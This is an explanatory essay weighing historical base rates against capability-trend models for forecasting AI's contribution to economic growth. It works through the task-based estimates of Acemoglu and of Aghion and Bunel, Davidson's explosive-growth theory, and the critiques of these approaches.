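# Should AI economic forecasts rely on historical base rates or capability trends?

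## Two ways to forecast AI's effect on growth

Economic growth is usually measured as the yearly increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists, banks, international bodies and AI researchers have estimated how much artificial intelligence will add to growth over the next decade. Their estimates range from under a tenth of a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect in the statistics, to about thirty points, which would make the economy more than ten times larger within ten years.

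Forecasts differ partly because forecasters use different methods. Those who rely on historical base rates look at how earlier technologies, such as electricity or the computer, affected growth, and expect something similar from AI. Those who rely on capability trends start from what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, then use a model of the economy to estimate growth if the improvement continues.

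### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traces the distinction between these two ways of forecasting to a textbook project in the 1970s. He had persuaded the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to write it. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half.

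He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long other teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox recalled, with some embarrassment, that about 40 percent of them had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. The group argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

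The two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. The team knew how many chapters it had planned and how long the first two had taken. But the first chapters were easier than the later ones, and plans don't allow for things like the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that delayed the work. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Here the reference class, or set of similar past cases, was Fox's other teams, and the base rates were their failure rate and the seven to ten years to finish. Fox already knew these figures but still wrote down about two years.

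In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed over-optimistic forecasts in general on the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios and leaves out statistics on past cases. The remedy is to start with the base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the case. Kahneman claims only that an outside view will give a roughly correct estimate "if the reference class is properly chosen", and he calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke.

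### Which past cases count as similar

That condition is hard to meet. A base rate is the rate of similar events, as the essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out, but somebody first has to decide which events are similar. This is the reference class problem, and solving it takes the kind of judgment the outside view was meant to replace. Fox had little trouble with it because he could think of quite a few teams doing nearly the same job, but AI forecasters have no comparable set of earlier AIs to consult.

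Suppose the class is "new technologies since 1870". Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that US GDP per person has grown at about 2 percent a year over that period, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption. Electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in those years, but no technology in the class lifted growth far above 2 percent and kept it there.

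The reference class could instead be all accelerations of growth since farming began. In the long-run estimates that Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. A forecaster who continues the pattern expects growth of 30 percent a year within a few decades. The curve that David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted to the same data reaches infinity in 2047.

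The economist Robin Hanson had interpreted much the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Another switch of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own figure is shorter, at a week to a month.

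These answers differ widely despite drawing on the same past, and the longer history is the less reliable guide. It contains only two jumps in growth since the hunter-gatherer era, and its early numbers are rough. Davidson concedes that growth may have been about constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, in which case there was no smooth acceleration to extend. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows enough to make a claim as specific as a next growth era with a doubling time between a month and a year. Davidson gives some weight to each series, with more on the steady 2 percent for the near future, where the data are recent and good, and more on the long acceleration for distant dates. That weighting favours the 2 percent for a forecast that stops in 2035.

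The weights still depend on whether AI is more like electricity or more like farming, and a forecaster cannot judge that without looking at how AI works. Choosing the reference class therefore already requires an inside view.

Economists use both the outside view and the inside view, so the two methods don't correspond to a split between economists and AI researchers. Hanson, an economist, derives his forecast of economic doublings within weeks directly from historical base rates. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reaches the estimate at the very bottom of the range by counting the tasks AI can take over, which is an inside-view calculation. Even a capability trend combines both methods, because the measurements are historical while the argument for extending that trend rather than another is about mechanism.

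### What the growth figures measure

Forecasters also differ in the quantity they predict. GDP growth includes whatever an economy gains just because more people are working. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In American businesses outside farming it rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so its growth reflects better methods and not longer hours or more machines. Statisticians find it by subtraction:

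TFP growth = output growth − (α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth)

Here α is capital's share of total costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the figures for 2025. Output grew 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Together the inputs grew 1.7 percent, which implies an α of about three-eighths, and TFP grew 0.8 percent. (Rounding accounts for the missing tenth.)

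A gain in TFP usually produces a larger gain in labour productivity, because better methods make it worth buying more equipment for each worker. In the standard growth model, the long-run gain in labour productivity is 1/(1 − α) times the gain in TFP, or 1.6 times with the American figures. GDP growth is roughly labour productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. If AI raises labour productivity but people work fewer hours, GDP grows less than labour productivity does.

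If growth rises from 2 percent to 3 percent, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 50 percent. Forecasts of AI's effect usually give the percentage points that AI adds to yearly growth, but some give a total for the decade, and the two are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.71 percent with a scenario of 18 percent GDP growth and calls the difference 25-fold. Because the 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and the 18 percent is a yearly rate, the difference is about 250-fold when both are expressed per year.

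Small differences in a yearly rate matter because growth compounds. An economy that grows at rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives these figures:

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The 4.7 percent row is the growth rate of Hanson's industrial era, when the economy doubled every 15 years. The 30 percent row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth", about ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) illustrates that pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

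### Two steps in every forecast

Any forecast of AI's effect on growth combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how the economy will use it. The second forecast covers both diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to productive everyday use, and how much output rises once the technology is in place. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) complain that public discussion usually conflates the two forecasts. Someone who predicts 2.5 percent growth may expect AI to stall, or may expect it to advance quickly while hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise around it, and different evidence would change their mind in each case.

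Their survey separates what AI can do from how it affects the economy. They questioned economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. Respondents first gave their overall forecasts for the American economy, then forecast the same quantities assuming AI had reached one of three levels of capability by 2030. At the lowest level, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and unload the dishwasher in some homes. At the highest, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work. They told respondents that these levels described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating the systems might still delay their use.

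A forecaster can use one method to predict what AI will be able to do and another to predict how fast firms will adopt it. For example, someone might extend the capability trend to 2030, then estimate the speed of adoption from the history of electricity, which according to AI Frontiers took 40 years to spread through the economy. Many of the economists in the survey reasoned roughly this way. They expected substantial progress in AI but growth close to the historical trend, citing base rates and slow adoption among their reasons.

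Forecasters disagree about which step accounts for most of their differences. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they differ mainly on the first, the pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues reject his argument because, in their data, most of the disagreement about the long run concerns the economic effects of highly capable AI.

### How far apart the forecasts are

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts of AI's effect on growth from 2025 to 2035. Most economists in the collection expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and most AI insiders expect it to add between 3 and 30. If the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, an extra 0.1 points a year would leave it about 1 percent larger after a decade than it would have been. An extra 1.5 points would leave it 16 percent larger, 3 points a third larger, and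 30 points about thirteen times as large.

The extended draft of November 2025 lists fourteen studies, ten of which put AI's effect on annual growth at 1.5 percentage points or less. The highest figure, 30, comes from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. The second highest, 18, comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, so a forecaster's profession is only a loose guide to the forecast. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also on the list, tried both methods on the same question. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by comparing AI with the electricity boom of the 1920s and the digital boom of the 1990s, and a median of 0.68 by calculating from the tasks AI can perform.

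Readers should not compare the figures in the list too closely, since the quantities behind them vary:

- The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, appears with 0.25 to 0.6 points in 2024 and 0.4 to 1.3 in 2025. The earlier range is for TFP and the later one for labour productivity. In terms of labour productivity the 2024 range was already 0.4 to 0.9, so much of the apparent upgrade is a change of measure.
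- The Bank for International Settlements appears with 2.5 points, which matches its result for GDP. The boost to productivity that it assumed was 1.5.
- Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, whenever that happens, and not to 2025 to 2035.
- Korinek and Suh's 18 stands in a column for extra growth, but in their simulation it is the whole growth rate, in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years.

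The forecasts also cover different places. The International Monetary Fund's 0.2 points are for Europe over five years, the European Central Bank's 0.29 points are for the euro area, and Epoch AI's 30 points are for the world.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. In May 2026, AI Frontiers still found forecasts from 0.1 to 30, and had to apply world and multi-country growth rates to American GDP to fit them on one chart. In a March 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected American GDP to grow about 2.5 percent a year. Cunningham's range for AI insiders was higher, at 3 to 30 points. One likely reason for the difference is that people who publish forecasts tend to have striking ones, while a survey also reaches colleagues who don't publish theirs.

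Putting every study on the same measure would shift most of the lower estimates by a few tenths of a point and the Bank for International Settlements' estimate by a full point. It would lower Korinek and Suh's estimate of 18 by about two points. None of these corrections would come close to closing the gap of almost thirty points.

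## The case for historical base rates

### Two percent through every invention

The case for base rates starts from the steadiness of American growth since 1870, through electricity, engines and computers. Aigazine's *Fed Charts AI's Economic Impact Through 2050* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart showing that growth per person averaged 1.9 percent a year. At that pace, the average American was about eighteen times as rich in 2025 as in 1870.

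Forecasters who rely on this record think those inventions sustained growth. The gains from any one technology run out once everybody has it, so growth would have faded without new ones. If AI is the next such technology, its contribution is already part of the trend, and the base rate for an economy with AI is about 2 percent. The modest AI scenario on the Dallas chart shows growth of 2.1 percent a year for ten years.

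American labour productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown only 1.6 percent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. If AI added 0.7 points a year, growth would only return to its 1947–2007 average.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that even the old pace of growth will return. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of the century after 1870 changed almost every part of life, and that many of those changes, such as replacing a city's horses with motor vehicles, can happen only once. He argues that computers and the internet changed a narrower part of the economy and raised productivity growth for only about a decade from the mid-1990s. He expects AI to extend these digital changes gradually. He also lists headwinds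 such as an ageing population, schooling levels that have stopped rising, inequality and public debt. These are reasons to expect slow growth overall, but they have no bearing on how much AI adds to it.

Gordon's argument about AI depends on AI being like computers. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. The electric dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it kept prompting further inventions and the microscope because it improved research. Baily and colleagues call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question, and a record of past growth cannot settle it.

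### The delay before a technology pays

Electricity took decades to raise productivity. In 1899, almost twenty years after the first central power stations opened, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* takes these figures from the work of the economic historian Paul David. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the period between 1919 and 1929, when it rose by five percentage points.

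Aghion and Bunel (2024) explain in *AI and Growth* why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. A steam or water-powered factory drove its machines from one long rotating shaft, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. At first, owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shaft. The gains came from the 1910s onwards, when small motors gave each machine its own power. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

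Steam and computers followed a similar course. The growth economist Robert Solow complained that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, the gains were slow to appear because the sectors that used steam were at first too small to affect the national figures, and because both technologies required firms to reorganise. With computers, firms had to reshape their administration.

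The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The San Francisco Fed (2026) counts nearly a hundred years, from the first generation of electric current in the 1830s. Aghion and Bunel count about thirty. They date AI from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and so expected the productivity gains within a few years of 2024. Counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a thirty-year delay would last until the 2050s.

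Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, draws a hopeful conclusion from the same history. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, contrasts recent leaps in AI performance with a slowdown that had cut measured productivity growth by half or more. Their explanation for such a mismatch became known as the productivity J-curve, after the shape that measured productivity traces on a graph. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends money and staff time on redesigning its work, training people and building software. Statisticians count this effort as a cost but mostly miss the asset it creates, so measured productivity stalls or dips. Later the asset raises output, and productivity seems to rise without any matching investment.

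MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* argues that the slowdown is no reason to downgrade AI's prospects, because earlier productivity surges also took years or decades to arrive, while factories were redesigned, highways were built and workers learned new skills. Gordon disagrees, and the two economists have a bet on it. The J-curve is hard to use as a forecast because flat productivity fits both the early part of a J and a technology with little to offer. It gives a reason to wait but no estimate of the eventual gain.

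### What earlier waves imply in numbers

Aghion and Bunel estimate how much AI will add to annual productivity growth by analogy with two earlier periods of technological change. In Europe, labour productivity grew 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1913 and 3.1 percent a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were electrifying. In the United States, it grew 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and 2.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. The differences give their two estimates for AI, 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points.

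This is a base-rate forecast, but its reference class has only two cases, both technologies that succeeded. It also attributes the whole acceleration in each case to one technology. Both waves ended, with growth falling back to 1.4 percent in Europe in 1933–1938 and 1.0 percent in the United States in 2008–2017, which supports Gordon's view of computers. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to fade in the same way once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless it also speeds up the production of ideas.

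Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, reaches a similar estimate based on the recent growth of investment in software, research and other intangible assets. His central estimate, in the abstract for MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 percentage points in Europe.

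### Acemoglu's count of tasks

Acemoglu (2024) estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI will raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is the best-known low forecast, and it is well below what these historical analogies imply.

His method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When one activity becomes slightly more efficient, TFP in the whole economy rises by the efficiency gain times that activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.2 percent of its resources. Applied to AI:

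TFP gain = GDP share of the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

The calculation then takes three steps:

1. AI could help with 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those. 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks.
2. AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of total costs. 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.
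3. 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year.

Extra investment would raise the gain in GDP to between 0.93 and 1.56 percent over the decade. Acemoglu then lowers the TFP estimate to 0.53 percent, because the early trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He assumes that about a quarter of the exposed tasks are harder to learn, with no clear measure of success, and that AI will save about a quarter as much on them.

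These three steps don't use the history of electricity or computers. Their inputs are what AI could do around 2023, what it cost and how much time it saved, so the method is an inside view that assumes capabilities stay mostly fixed. He uses history only in his caveats, such as that the flat part of the J-curve may last twenty years or more. He also leaves out AI's effect on science, arguing that large advances there "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", which is the first assumption that someone extending a capability trend would reject.

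### Where the inputs come from

The 20 percent comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 to rate 19,265 work tasks from a database of American occupations. In such studies, a task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering its quality (*The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026). Acemoglu used a finer index from the same study and counted only tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) objects to using a model as the rater and points out that such scores rest on no external evidence or explicit reasoning, although the IMF and the OECD draw on related methods.

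The 23 percent figure is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, and Acemoglu applies it to every kind of AI because he has no other source. Aghion and Bunel object that the figure also assumes that the cost of AI stays constant for ten years. In the Svanberg study, the share of tasks that are profitable to automate rises to about 50 percent if costs fall 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. Acemoglu replies that firms also pay for data and programming, so cheaper computing doesn't reduce the total cost by the same proportion.

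The 27 percent is the average of two early trials:

- Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher.
- Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed the rollout of an AI assistant at a customer service company. Staff who had it resolved queries 14 percent faster on average, while the best fifth did not improve at all.

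In a third trial, programmers with GitHub's Copilot built a web server 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves this trial out because the task was unusually well defined and Copilot had trained extensively for it. Including it would raise the estimated ten-year gain to 0.89 percent. Aghion and Bunel include it and use 25 percent for customer service, the level the gain reached after a few months, which gives them an average of 40 percent.

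The share of exposed tasks affects the forecast more than the choice of trials does. If AI could do every exposed task perfectly and for free, using it would always be profitable and labour costs on those tasks would fall to zero. The formula would then give 0.20 × 0.535, or 10.7 percent over ten years, which is about one percentage point a year. No improvement in AI can raise the result further while the exposed share stays at 20 percent, a figure based on GPT-4's ratings.

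### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the formula. They use 60 percent for exposure, from a study that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and 50 percent for the profitable share. Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. The central estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, and the higher exposure figure alone accounts for a factor of three.

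Their 0.68 also agrees with their historical analogies once those are converted from labour productivity to TFP. Dividing the analogies by the American ratio of 1.6 gives 0.5 to 0.8 points of TFP. So counting tasks with less cautious inputs gives about the same answer as the historical analogies.

The newest inputs come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work through three scenarios to 2030. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them with the earlier papers:

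| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable or in use | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
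| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

In the extreme scenario reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment is nearly 12 percent. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, but they show that a formula known for producing very small estimates can also produce very large ones.

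The third row uses logarithms because the cost saved and the extra output per hour are nearly equal for small gains but far apart for large ones. A task that takes 80 percent less time yields 400 percent more output per hour. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates Acemoglu's formula with measured gains from newer models, assumes that task times keep falling 8 percent a year, and gets 20 percent productivity growth over a decade. With 19.9 percent of tasks exposed, even saving 100 percent of the cost of those tasks would yield less than that. The 20 percent figure must therefore count extra output, which has no upper limit, so it is hard to compare with 0.66 percent.

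*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without its help, and that it cut that time by about 80 percent. On those estimates, if the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, and total factor productivity about 1.1 points faster.

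Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points. When it counted only the work that Claude completes successfully, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for people using the chat service and 1.0 for businesses that build Claude into their own software. If the tasks within a job also depend on one another, so that slow ones hold back the rest, the estimates fall to 0.8 and 0.6.

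Even these figures may be too high, because Claude estimated the time savings itself and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to do well. On the other hand, the calculation assumes AI will stay at its November 2025 level for a decade, and Anthropic notes that better models could do more tasks and fail less often.

Banks and international bodies mostly use variants of the same formula. The IMF's low estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's own inputs over five years, and Cunningham reports the IMF's warning that regulation could cut the gains by more than 30 percent. The OECD's economists have raised their estimate. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) add up the gains across 65 American industries and find up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points is higher mainly because the bank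 assumes AI could eventually take over as much as a quarter of current work. The bank also checks its estimate against history, noting that the electric motor and the personal computer gave boosts of about that size.

### Slow diffusion, even with very capable AI

Forecasts based on counting the tasks AI can do are open to the objection that it will soon be able to do more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for slow change without assuming that AI will stay weak. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed, and they expect the economic effects to take decades.

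*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of these limits lie outside the AI systems, so better AI cannot remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The guide even applies this argument to AI that improves itself. It also says that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing anyone finds its view.

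That makes their position unusually robust to news about AI capabilities, but it also means only evidence about adoption can count against it. They give no figure for growth and assign no probabilities to their predictions. They do concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The new essay puts more weight on how institutions could shorten such delays, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs. If these reforms succeed, past delays will be a less reliable guide to future ones.

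Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reasons similarly and estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Government, health care and education change slowly, and they take up more of the economy as other things get cheaper. Half a point is still a lot if it lasts, since over forty years it makes an economy 22 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

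### A capability explosion with single-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept more of the technologists' view of AI than any of these authors do. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they still consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

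One way to judge a growth forecast is to think first about how rich the country will be and only then about its growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles an economy in 15 years, whereas 16.6 percent makes it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. People who find 16 percent growth plausible may hesitate when they see how large the economy would become.

Moll and Imas grant that nothing in growth theory forbids such rates. A textbook model produces them easily once machines can replace workers, because a shortage of labour then no longer limits output. But they argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

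- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and don't shift their money to personal services, messy jobs or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

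If each of the five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were unrelated, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 percent. But they are related, because AI that automates research would probably also find ways to automate other work, and fast automation would give firms a reason to invest. The chance that all five hold could therefore be a good deal higher than 17 percent.

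The 4 to 5 percent figure isn't a base rate either, because it is more than twice the average American growth rate since 1870. To reach it, AI would have to add two to three percentage points a year, more than either of Aghion and Bunel's historical waves added. Moll and Imas say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast, but they have bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win that bet even if growth reached 14 percent.

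## The case for capability trends

The theory behind the highest growth forecasts is that AI could let an economy produce workers the way it produces machines. Davidson set out this theory in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

### An economy that can buy workers

An economy produces output from capital, labour and ideas. Part of that output goes into new machines, which raise output again. This loop soon weakens, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. In Davidson's example, handing out more laptops makes people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use them.

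For most of history, a second feedback loop ran through population. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a field or a plough. Twice as many farmers on twice as many farms therefore produce twice as much with the same methods, and more than that with better ones. As a result, growth sped up as the economy got larger.

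The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth settled near 2 percent. If AI could do any job more cheaply than a person, it would restore the loop. Extra output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce still more output and ideas.

New ideas also get harder to find, which might be expected to stop the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Epoch AI's review of the arguments, give the condition under which growth still accelerates:

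β + λ/φ > 1

The term β is how strongly output responds to the inputs that investment can increase, and λ/φ is how strongly technology responds to research effort. For the American economy they put λ/φ at 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. At present investment can increase capital but not the number of people, so β is roughly capital's share of costs, or three-eighths. β and λ/φ therefore sum to about 0.7, so growth does not accelerate. If AI could do all the work, investment would increase labour too, which would raise β to about 1 and the sum to about 1.3. Doubling every input would then multiply output by 2.5.

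Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplies two lower bounds, 30 percent for the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and one-third for the chance that it then produces explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report, his overall estimate is about 30 percent. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow, because a population that grows more slowly supplies fewer new researchers.

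Davidson also doubted that explosive growth would happen before about 2040, partly because of seven tests the economist William Nordhaus had run on American data up to 2014. Nordhaus looked for patterns in productivity, wages and capital that should precede an AI-driven explosion in growth. Five tests gave evidence against one, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Anyone who uses Davidson's theory to forecast 30 percent growth by 2035 has to add a claim he did not make, that AI able to replace most workers is only a few years away.

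### What 12,000 years of growth can show

Davidson's report also takes an outside view. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, without using any information about AI. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

Davidson doesn't adopt them, because the model assumes that more output still leads to more people, which has been false in rich countries since about 1880. As a result, models of this type typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7 percent a year, twice the actual rate. When Davidson adjusts the calculation to start from actual growth, explosive growth arrives about 40 years later.

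The older data are ambiguous too. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions, from Eurasia to Flinders Island near Tasmania, that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their starting populations, as the theory predicts. Chance would produce that order once in 120 tries, but larger regions also had other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Growth around the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's model can easily explain, which suggests a single jump instead of a smooth acceleration. Davidson concludes that the long-run models should be trusted only if AI can replace human workers.

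In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones disputes the use of history at all. Davidson had treated the rise in growth from 0.3 to 3 percent as a precedent for another tenfold rise, to 30 percent. Jones replies that the tenfold figure depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. Whichever figure is right, growth rose by about three percentage points, and it has never risen by anything like 30.

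Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive and says he now relies on it less, but still finds the argument "somewhat persuasive". He imagines two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. One objects that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 points, so 3 percent is out of the question, and that economist would have been wrong. The example shows that Jones's rule can fail, though Davidson chose the case knowing how it turned out. He claims only that history gives no grounds for dismissing 30 percent without looking further.

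Jones also objects that growth of 30 percent a year would raise incomes about 700-fold in 25 years (he rounds this to 1,000), while American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. He also points out that as goods become cheaper to make, they shrink as a share of the economy. Farming once made up about half of American GDP and now makes up a couple of percent, even though one combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30 percent a year without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not make trips across town faster.

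Davidson answers that incomes could rise a long way without new inventions. Average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, and some people already spend $1 million a year. If AI let everybody consume what those people do, output per person would be 100 times larger, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. But AI cannot make more of some things the rich buy, such as houses in the centre of a capital city, because they are scarce by nature.

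### Two more routes to 30 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu's review adds two routes to explosive growth that don't need Davidson's loop of ideas. One is that the AI workforce could grow very quickly by itself. With technology held constant, they find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. A common estimate is that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. On the hardware of 2023, that much computation cost about $15,000 a year. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, which many countries do.

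The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If one cost $45,000, the economy would have to save 43 percent. The lower figure also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, which nobody has shown for the full range of human work.

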